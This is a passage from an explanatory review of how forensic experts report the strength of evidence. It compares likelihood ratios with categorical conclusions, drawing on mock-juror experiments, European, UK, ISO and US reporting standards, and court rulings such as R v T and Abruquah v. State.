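A better test is whether people's final odds equal the expert's LR, as they would if people ignored everything else in the case. Thompson, Grady and Morrison (2025), in *Does explaining the meaning of likelihood ratios improve lay understanding?*, ran this test using videos of an expert who compared voice recordings and reported an LR of 30 or 3,000. For some participants, the expert also explained what an LR means. The test has to exclude people who start at even odds, because for them the fallacy and the correct answer give the same number. According to the review's figures, 17% of the remaining participants who heard no explanation gave answers that fitted the fallacy, compared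 with 13% of those who heard one. The difference could easily be due to chance. At those rates, about two members of a twelve-person jury would make the mistake.

Only 3% of people who heard the explanation, and under 1% of the others, multiplied their prior odds by the expert's LR, as it taught. The explanation itself may have been part of the reason. Its first worked example started from even odds, where an LR and the posterior odds are equal, so it could have taught some people the fallacy it was meant to prevent.

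### When "weak support" counts against the prosecution

In 2013, Kristy Martire and her colleagues published an experiment in which an expert gave mock jurors an LR of 4.5, 450 or 495,000 for a shoeprint, or an equivalent phrase. Perkins writes in *Helping jurors understand forensic reports* that the responses to the weakest evidence worried the researchers. An LR of 4.5 made participants think the defendant slightly more likely to be guilty, as it should. But when the expert instead called the evidence "weak or limited" support for the prosecution's proposition, more than half thought him less likely to be guilty than before.

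Martire calls this the weak evidence effect. In a second study, published in 2014, it appeared in 64% of participants who heard only the phrase and 13% of those who heard a number. Showing people the whole scale of phrases, with the range of LRs for each, reduced the rate for phrases from 64% to 32%.

A juror could have a reason to react this way. Suppose she expects an examiner to find strong support in most cases where the suspect's shoe made the mark. If she thinks he would say "weak support" in 5% of cases where the shoe made the mark and in 10% of cases where it did not, her LR for the phrase is 1/2, and she should lower her odds. But the same reasoning would apply to "4.5 times more likely", and people mostly did not lower their odds after hearing the number. The wording therefore seems to be the main cause, since "weak support" can sound like a criticism of the prosecution's case.

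The other worrying result was that participants found LRs of 450 and 495,000 similarly incriminating, although the second is 1,100 times as large. Allowing for laboratory error again explains part of this. A juror who thinks the laboratory has a 1 in 500 chance of wrongly reporting a correspondence should treat the two reports as LRs of about 240 and 500, which makes the second only about twice as strong as the first.

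Morrison and colleagues looked for a pattern across experiments and suggest that people may sort LRs into low and high, with a boundary somewhere between 100 and 450. If they are right, jurors lose most of the detail that makes a numerical scale more informative than a short list of words. But they formed this idea after seeing the results, and most of the experiments used only two LRs. They recommend testing at least two values on each side of the proposed boundary.

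### Test results in place of an LR

Lund and Iyer would have experts tell jurors how they performed in tests. The closest experimental comparison is *Diagnostic information produces better calibrated judgments about forensic comparison evidence* (Ribeiro, McKimmie and Tangen, 2022), which uses "diagnostic information" to mean how often examiners are right and wrong.

In the first experiment, 738 people, nearly all living in England, read about a murder and a fingerprint on the victim's windowsill. Half read that an examiner had reported an LR, which varied among participants across five values from 5 to 550,000. (The article's example of the strongest version says 5.5 million.) The other half read that the examiner had declared a match, and were told how accurately a group of examiners had judged 100 matching and 100 non-matching pairs. In the strongest version, the examiners judged 99 pairs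 of each kind correctly. In the weakest, they judged 50 of each kind correctly, no better than guessing.

Participants then rated from 0 to 100 how likely it was that the print was the defendant's. Their ratings rose with the strength of the evidence in both groups, but much more steeply in the group given test results. The test results also affected ratings of how likely the defendant was to be guilty, but the researchers detected no effect of the size of the LR on those ratings.

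"Better calibrated" in the title refers to this greater sensitivity, not to whether the participants' probabilities were closer to the truth or to what Bayes' rule would give. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that their five LRs and five accuracy levels are not equivalent, which makes the result much harder to interpret than the title suggests. The table shows the answers a perfect Bayesian would give, starting from even odds and taking each report at face value.

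| Examiners' accuracy | LR of a declared match | Bayesian's answer | LR reported | Bayesian's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 50% | 5 | 83% |
| 63% | 1.7 | 63% | 55 | 98% |
| 75% | 3 | 75% | 550 | 99.8% |
| 88% | 7.3 | 88% | 5,500 | 99.98% |
| 99% | 99 | 99% | 550,000 | 99.9998% |

The Bayesian's answers rise by 49 points with test results and by only 17 with LRs. She would look "better calibrated" with test results too, although she understands both perfectly. If she had started at odds of 1 to 100, her answers would instead rise more with LRs (from 5% to nearly 100%) than with test results (from 1% to 50%). Participants gave their ratings only after reading the expert's evidence, so the experiment cannot show which starting point is closer to theirs.

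A second experiment, with 499 people, tested what happens when jurors get both kinds of information. Some saw an LR of 5.5 million, some saw test results with an accuracy of 63% or 99%, and some saw both.

| What participants saw | Average rating that the print was the defendant's |
|---|---|
| Accuracy of 63% | 63 |
| Accuracy of 63% and LR of 5.5 million | 66 |
| Accuracy of 99% | about 88 |
| Accuracy of 99% and LR of 5.5 million | 90 |
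| LR of 5.5 million only | 84 |

The article gives the same average for the third group as for the last, presumably by mistake. Its other figures imply that the third group's average was about 88. Adding the LR to the test results raised the ratings by about three points, which could be due to chance. Adding poor test results to the LR lowered them by 17 points. Contrary to what Ribeiro and colleagues had expected, the enormous LR did not distract people from the test results.

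This is encouraging for Lund and Iyer. A juror who learns that examiners wrongly declare a match for 37 of 100 non-matching pairs has good reason to distrust the figure of 5.5 million, and ordinary people seem to see this without training. But in a 1995 study by Koehler and colleagues, telling mock jurors that the laboratory's error rate was 0.1% or 2% did not affect their verdicts. Ribeiro and colleagues think their participants did better because they read how the test worked and saw the counts, whereas Koehler's were given a single sentence.

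It is less clear whether people understood the test results. Participants who saw an accuracy of 63% gave an average rating of 63. That is correct for someone who started at even odds, but participants who just copied the number would have given the same rating. Copying would be another form of the prosecutor's fallacy, since a juror who started at odds of 1 to 100 should end below 2%. Real test results, such as the Noblis study's separate rates for mated and non-mated pairs, would be harder to copy, because neither rate looks like an answer to the juror's question.

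Morrison and colleagues object to pairing LRs with error rates. An error rate describes how often examiners are wrong when they say "match" or "no match", and an examiner who reports an LR says neither. This is a fair criticism of the second experiment, and Lund and Iyer could agree with it, because their juror needs to know how often the examiner gives an LR of that size for mated and non-mated pairs. The criticism does not apply to participants in the first experiment who heard "match" together with a record of match decisions.

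Brandon Garrett, William Crozier and Rebecca Grady (2020) varied both the expert's conclusion and the judge's instructions. Mock jurors heard a category or an LR for a fingerprint or a voice, and some of the instructions mentioned error rates. According to a summary by CSAFE, a US research centre for forensic statistics, jurors gave fingerprints more weight than voices, but relied on fingerprints less when told about error rates. Information about errors may matter most for the kinds of evidence that people already trust.

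### What counts as the right answer

Morrison and colleagues conclude that existing research does not show how best to present an LR. Numbers produce fewer weak evidence effects than words. They may also produce more prosecutor's fallacies, but much of that increase could come from how researchers asked the question. For example, Dutch researchers asked criminal justice professionals whether there was more than a 50% chance that a fingermark was the suspect's, and counted "yes" as the fallacy. When given an LR of 5 million, at least 40% said yes. But anyone who accepts that LR and starts with odds better than 1 to 5 million should say yes.

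In seven of the papers, participants received an LR for the source of a trace and then answered questions about guilt. A juror may accept that the defendant left a print at the scene and still think he had an innocent reason to be there. Nearly all the experiments presented LRs without explanation, and most presented them in writing. All of them tested individuals, although jurors deliberate together.

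The review scores an answer as "orthodox" if the effective LR is close to the expert's LR, which makes deferential Bayes the correct answer. The juror in the burglary example, who treats a reported 10,000 as 60 because examiners make mistakes, would fail. Morrison and colleagues recognise the problem, noting that people in the 2025 video experiment who thought better of the testimony also gave it more weight, which "may be a perfectly reasonable thing to do". They propose asking participants for the odds they would reach if they accepted the expert's LR, to show whether they understood the number, and for their own final odds, to show whether they believed it.

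In the newest comparison of scales, Bali and Martire (2025) gave mock jurors a complete expert report containing a match probability, an LR, a phrase or a category, and asked how much weight they would give it. The format had no significant effect. *Current state*, a 2026 review of DNA evidence, takes this as support for LRs, arguing that they are no harder to understand than categories. But people can give two reports the same weight without understanding either, and the two may not deserve the same weight. The experiment does suggest that jurors who read a full report pay attention to much besides the wording of the conclusion. Earlier experiments that showed people only a short extract may have exaggerated the effect of the format.

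### Using this evidence to choose a scale

If most jurors confuse an LR with the odds, that is a reason to explain it better or report something else, but it doesn't show that the LR is the wrong measure of evidence. Good's theorem is about what a consistent person's probabilities imply, so its truth doesn't depend on whether jurors understand the LR. Similarly, even if jurors found the word "identification" perfectly clear, that conclusion would still depend on the examiner's assumptions about the rest of the case.

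Morrison and colleagues start from the premise that any expression of strength other than an LR is "not logically tenable", so they ask only how to present LRs. Lund and Iyer reject that premise. Someone who hasn't decided between them needs an experiment in which some jurors hear an LR, others hear a category with the examiner's test record, and the researchers know the truth. Researchers could take pairs of prints from a black-box study, show mock jurors what examiners actually reported about each pair on each scale, and measure how close the jurors' probabilities come to the right answers. This would test the examiners' skill with a scale and the jurors' understanding of it together. In most experiments so far, researchers made up the expert's conclusion, so there was no track record against which to check a reported LR of 5.5 million.

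Martire and van Golde (2026), in *Auditing the logical sufficiency of expert evidence*, checked the reports and testimony of several experts in one Australian criminal case. The evidence was usually detailed, but it often lacked information about how well the experts could do the task and how consistent they were, which is the kind of information that had most influenced Ribeiro and colleagues' participants. A single older case can't show how common this is.

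## 2009 to 2026: what standards and courts ask experts to report

Most experts use the reporting scale their laboratory's rules set rather than choosing their own. In Europe those rules increasingly call for likelihood ratios, while the US Department of Justice has its firearms examiners report categories. The two best-known official reviews of American forensic science focused less on the scale than on how often examiners are wrong.

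### LR reporting in Europe

In 2009 the Association of Forensic Science Providers, which represented laboratories in the UK and Ireland, published a standard that made the LR the basis of "evaluative" opinions, which are opinions on how strongly findings support one account of events over another. ENFSI, the European network of forensic institutes, built its 2015 guideline on that standard. The Netherlands Forensic Institute's *European guideline for evaluative reporting in forensic science* (2015) describes a plan to apply the approach in nearly sixty laboratories. The Dutch institute had used the approach in every department since 2010, though its examiners usually expressed the LR in words.

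ENFSI justifies the rule by calling the LR a "logically defensible" way to reason, and it accepts no other method for assessing the strength of findings. It also relies on the division of roles in court, where experts may give the probability of the findings but not of the propositions. An expert without enough data may use her experience if she can explain it. If she reports in words, she must choose the phrase based on the LR and indicate the LR's order of magnitude.

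The guideline gives an example of how a bare description can mislead. An examiner finds two rare fibres on a victim and can't distinguish them from those of the suspect's jacket. The alleged assault should have left many fibres, so finding only two is less incriminating than it sounds. Suppose she puts the probability of finding only two at 1 in 100 if the assault happened and 1 in 50 if it did not, perhaps because both people had used the same bus seat. Her LR is then 1/2, so the fibres slightly favour the suspect.

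ENFSI also suggests that experts explore how the LR changes when they assign different probabilities. This is a small version of the analysis Lund and Iyer later proposed, but the guideline does not require experts to report the results.

In *Discussion on how to implement a verbal scale in a forensic laboratory*, Marquis, Biedermann and colleagues (2016) give two reasons for using words. Experts without hard data are often uneasy about giving numbers, and many recipients find numbers difficult. They would abandon the phrases if both groups learned to handle LRs. The top phrase in their proposed scale covers LRs of both 10,000 and a billion, so they advise experts never to give the phrase alone.

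### Numbers, ranges and words in England and Wales

The Forensic Science Regulator published new guidance in January 2026, in support of a Forensic Science Regulator code of practice that took effect the previous October. Where there are enough data, the regulator prefers a calculated LR. How precisely the expert should state it depends on what she has to work with:

- With a relevant, reliable and large enough dataset, she gives the LR to two significant figures, or one if it is below 10.
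- With limited data that another expert can inspect, she gives an order of magnitude and a phrase.
- With only her experience, she gives a phrase and explains that other experts may disagree.

This should discourage experts from presenting a guess as a calculation, but two significant figures can still suggest too much precision. In the example of the broken window, three ways of smoothing the same data gave LRs of 196, 184 and 72. An expert who considered the 2,269 samples adequate would report 200, 180 or 72, depending on the smoothing. The court could not tell from the rounded figure that a different amount of smoothing could have cut it by more than half.

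When data are limited, the regulator suggests that experts report the observations as "between ten and one hundred times more probable" under one proposition than under the other. Alice, the ideal juror in Lund and Iyer's example, could treat this interval as one more report to interpret, although Berger and Slooten had argued that nobody could use such an interval rationally.

The regulator's phrases also differ from the ones ENFSI offered as an example:

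| LR | ENFSI, 2015 | Regulator, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | Weak support | No more probable |
| 5 | Weak support | Slightly more probable |
| 50 | Moderate support | More probable |
| 500 | Moderately strong support | Much more probable |
| 5,000 | Strong support | Very much more probable |
| 50,000 | Very strong support | No phrase |

The regulator's wording avoids "weak support", a phrase many mock jurors had taken as evidence for the other side. But its lowest step is inaccurate, because findings with an LR of 2.5 *are* more probable under one proposition than the other. Three independent findings of that strength have a combined LR of about 16.

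Another of the regulator's rules requires an expert to tell the court how widely other experts' opinions are likely to vary, and why, which is close to what Lund and Iyer wanted in 2017. For instance, if the data are limited and the assumptions controversial, she should expect a broad range of opinion. This gives jurors some warning that her LR is personal, but they can't tell from "broad" whether another expert might report half her figure or a thousandth of it.

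The regulator also wants laboratories to "calibrate" their experts. In its account of proficiency tests, this means checking how far an expert agrees with other experts, which doesn't show whether her LRs are the right size. Everyone in a laboratory might report an LR of a billion for prints when the evidence supports only 10,000. The guidance does recommend tests in which the organisers know the truth, if possible without the experts knowing they are being tested.

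### What the international standard requires

In June 2025 the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) published two parts of its forensic standard, ISO 21043. *Forensic sciences — Part 4* (2025) covers interpretation, and *Forensic sciences — Part 5* (2025) covers reporting. Part 4 allows several types of opinion, including LRs, explanations, estimates and categories. But an examiner who weighs competing propositions "shall assess the ratio of the probabilities of the observations", as quoted in *The Trojan Horse of ‘Impossibility’* (Kotsoglou and Biedermann, 2026). She must therefore assess an LR, but she may express it in numbers or words.

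*A guide to ISO 21043 forensic sciences* (Morrison, Elliot and colleagues, 2025) describes the LR framework as logically correct, and *Best practice for forensic anthropology reporting*, a 2026 statement by European forensic anthropologists, describes the standard in similar terms. The standard is less demanding about tests. It requires interpretation methods to be suitable for their intended use ("shall") but only recommends that validation studies support them ("should"). Alice learns little from an LR without test results, so for her these priorities should be reversed.

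ISO permits a categorical opinion only when the examiner judges that the observations would be impossible if any alternative proposition were true. In principle, this answers the objection that a categorical conclusion depends on the examiner's prior odds and her view of the harm done by mistakes. If the observations really are impossible under every alternative, the likelihood ratio is infinite, and anyone whose prior odds were above zero should now be certain of the proposition, however harmful they think a mistake would be.

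Kotsoglou and Biedermann accept that this is the logically correct condition but argue that examiners can almost never know that it is true. A firearms examiner may have compared the bullet with only one gun, and she dismisses all others without examining them because of a general belief that no two guns leave the same marks. Kotsoglou and Biedermann contrast this with the board game *Guess Who?*, in which players can see every face they have to eliminate. They make an exception for cases with a short, complete list of possible sources.

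They also object that an examiner who rounds a small probability down to zero takes a decision that belongs to the court. How many alternatives someone needs to rule out depends partly on what is at stake, and they think the legal system should decide that. But this division of roles doesn't necessarily favour a bare LR. Kotsoglou and Biedermann cite a 1953 Scottish judgment, which English courts have approved, that requires experts to supply "the necessary scientific criteria for testing the accuracy of their conclusions". Test results would meet this requirement better than either an LR or a category alone.

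The regulator in England allows categorical exclusions, and ISO's example of a categorical opinion is an exclusion. The reasoning is that one real difference can rule out a source, whereas no amount of agreement can rule out every other source. But examiners have to recognise a real difference, and in the Noblis tests fingerprint examiners made errors more often on the exclusions this reasoning permits than on identifications. They wrongly excluded the true source in about 1 in 13 mated comparisons, but made false identifications in only about 1 in 700 non-mated ones.

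ISO standards are voluntary, but they matter more when the bodies that accredit laboratories refer to them. In 2025 a letter with more than 50 signatories criticised guidance from European Accreditation, the umbrella organisation for national accreditation bodies. Morrison, Biedermann and colleagues (2026) report that the organisation then deleted the two forensic examples from the guidance and referred readers to ISO 21043 for opinions in forensic science. The revised guidance is dated 26 January 2026.

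### Categories in the United States

The US Department of Justice's *Uniform Language for Testimony and Reports for the Forensic Firearms/Toolmarks Discipline* (2023) applies to the Department's own examiners, who report "source identification", "source exclusion" or "inconclusive". An examiner makes an identification when she would not expect another source to produce the same combination of individual marks. This condition is weaker than ISO's, because something can be possible even if the examiner does not expect it.

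The examiner must not add that she has excluded all other sources. Kotsoglou and Biedermann call this illogical, because if a particular gun fired the bullet, no other gun did. They are right if the words are taken literally, but the ban makes more sense as a limit on how certain an examiner may sound. Jurors must still work out how an identification differs from a claim to have excluded all other sources. An amendment to the federal rule on expert testimony took effect in 2023, and the US Department of Justice decided that its own uniform language needed no changes.

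State and local examiners mostly use the Association of Firearm and Tool Mark Examiners' range of conclusions, the five-step scale with three grades of inconclusive. The association accepts an identification when the chance that another tool made the marks is so remote that examiners consider it a practical impossibility. That is a claim about what trained examiners can tell from marks, so tests need to support it. Oklahoma's state investigation bureau (OSBI, 2025) lists both the association's glossary and the Department of Justice's language among the references in its firearms manual. The manual took effect in October 2025 but cites the 2019 version of the department's language.

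A proposed national standard, OSAC's *Standard Test Method for the Examination and Comparison of Toolmarks* (2025), is also intended for attributing marks to a source. Three laboratory managers interviewed for *Probabilistic reporting and algorithms in forensic science* thought that words like "identification" can hide uncertainty. They considered probabilistic reports better in theory, but worried that jurors would misunderstand the numbers or rely on them too heavily. Experiments with mock jurors give only limited support to this argument for categories.

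### What the American reviews asked for

In 2009 the US National Research Council reviewed forensic science for Congress. It concluded that, apart from nuclear DNA analysis, no forensic method had been rigorously shown to link a trace to a particular person or source with a high degree of certainty. It called for research on accuracy and for reports that state their uncertainty.

In 2016, the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST) was more specific. For methods that depend on an examiner's judgment, it wanted black-box studies and evidence that the particular examiner could apply the method reliably. It accepted fingerprint comparison, but warned that the false positive rate could be as high as 1 in 306 according to one study and 1 in 18 according to another. It found only one suitably designed study of firearms, the 2014 Ames study, and considered that too little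 to establish the method's validity.

Alice needs the tested performance that PCAST demands, but she needs it expressed as an LR rather than an error rate. In the Ames study, examiners made 22 false identifications in 2,180 non-mated comparisons. PCAST left out the 735 inconclusive answers and reported an error rate of 1 in 66, with an upper limit of 1 in 46. A juror who hears "identification" needs to know how often examiners give that answer among *all* non-mated comparisons, which is about 1 in 99. Examiners gave it in 1,075 of 1,090 mated comparisons, so her LR is about 98. Leaving out the inconclusives on both sides would lower it to about 65, because that ignores how much more often examiners reached a definite answer when the gun was the same.

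PCAST's rate is therefore cautious in this example, but it would not be in every study. The Department of Justice declined to adopt the council's recommendations.

### Two courts, two scales

In *R v T* (2010), the Court of Appeal of England and Wales considered a footwear examiner's evidence in a murder case. The examiner had compared marks at the scene with a pair of Nike trainers. About a fifth of the shoes in a forensic database had the same sole pattern, so he assigned the pattern an LR of 5. He multiplied this by 10 for the size and 2 for the wear, which gave 100. His report described the result as moderate support, but the calculation appeared only in his notes.

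The court quashed the conviction. It objected that the examiner had not disclosed his method and that nobody had reliable figures for how common such shoes were. It said these calculations should be used only for DNA and possibly other fields with a firm statistical basis. Footwear examiners could still say from experience, for example, that a shoe "could have made" a mark.

The objection to secrecy was sound, and the data were a real problem. Sales figures suggested that the pattern was much rarer among shoes in general than in the database, and the right figure depended on whose shoes might have left the marks. But this difficulty remains when the examiner gives no number. An examiner who says only that a shoe "could have made" the marks tells jurors even less about how many other shoes could have made them, so jurors have to guess. Forensic statisticians responded with a series of articles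 arguing that the court had misunderstood likelihood ratios.

The regulator accepts part of the court's reasoning in the 2026 guidance, which requires experts to disclose their data and give less precise LRs when the data are poor. But the guidance doesn't confine LRs to fields with firm statistics, and it lists the sole pattern, size and wear in a footwear mark as findings that may together have a high LR. A regulator can't overrule the Court of Appeal, so an expert who follows the guidance could still face an objection based on *R v T*.

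The Supreme Court of Maryland limited categorical testimony in *Abruquah v. State* (2023). A firearms examiner had testified without qualification that bullets from a killing came from the defendant's revolver. By four votes to three, the court held that the trial judge should not have allowed the testimony, and ordered a new trial. The majority was not persuaded that the low error rates in published studies applied to casework. The rates depended heavily on how researchers counted inconclusive answers, and examiners who compared the same items twice often changed their conclusions. The majority thought the evidence could support testimony that the marks were consistent with those from the revolver, but not that the revolver had fired the bullets.

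So the ruling rests on tested performance and doesn't require an LR. But the strength of "consistent with" depends on when the examiner uses it. If she says it only when she would previously have said "identification", it has the same LR as the old phrase, about 109 on Ypma's figures for bullets. If she says it whenever nothing rules the gun out, which happens in 98% of mated comparisons and 40% of non-mated ones, its LR is about 2.5. A juror can't tell which practice she follows unless someone asks. England's regulator tells experts to avoid "consistent with" when the defence has offered no account of its own, because the findings may be consistent with the alternative too.

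### Firearms evidence in Canada

Canadian courts have admitted firearms comparisons for nearly a century, largely on examiners' claims that the technique is reliable. Sara Gordon, a law professor at the University of British Columbia, criticises this practice in an article that Legal Theory Blog featured in December 2026. She argues that flaws in existing studies may make error rates look too low, and that examiners testify with more certainty than the studies support. Gordon wants judges to examine the evidence more strictly before admitting it, and to limit examiners to conclusions with empirical support.

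She also fears that courts will give categorical testimony too much weight, so her argument is about comprehension as well as performance. In an interview with The Canadian Press in November 2026, she added that most Canadian firearms examiners are police officers, who may know things about the case that bias their comparisons. Such bias can affect an LR as well as an identification.
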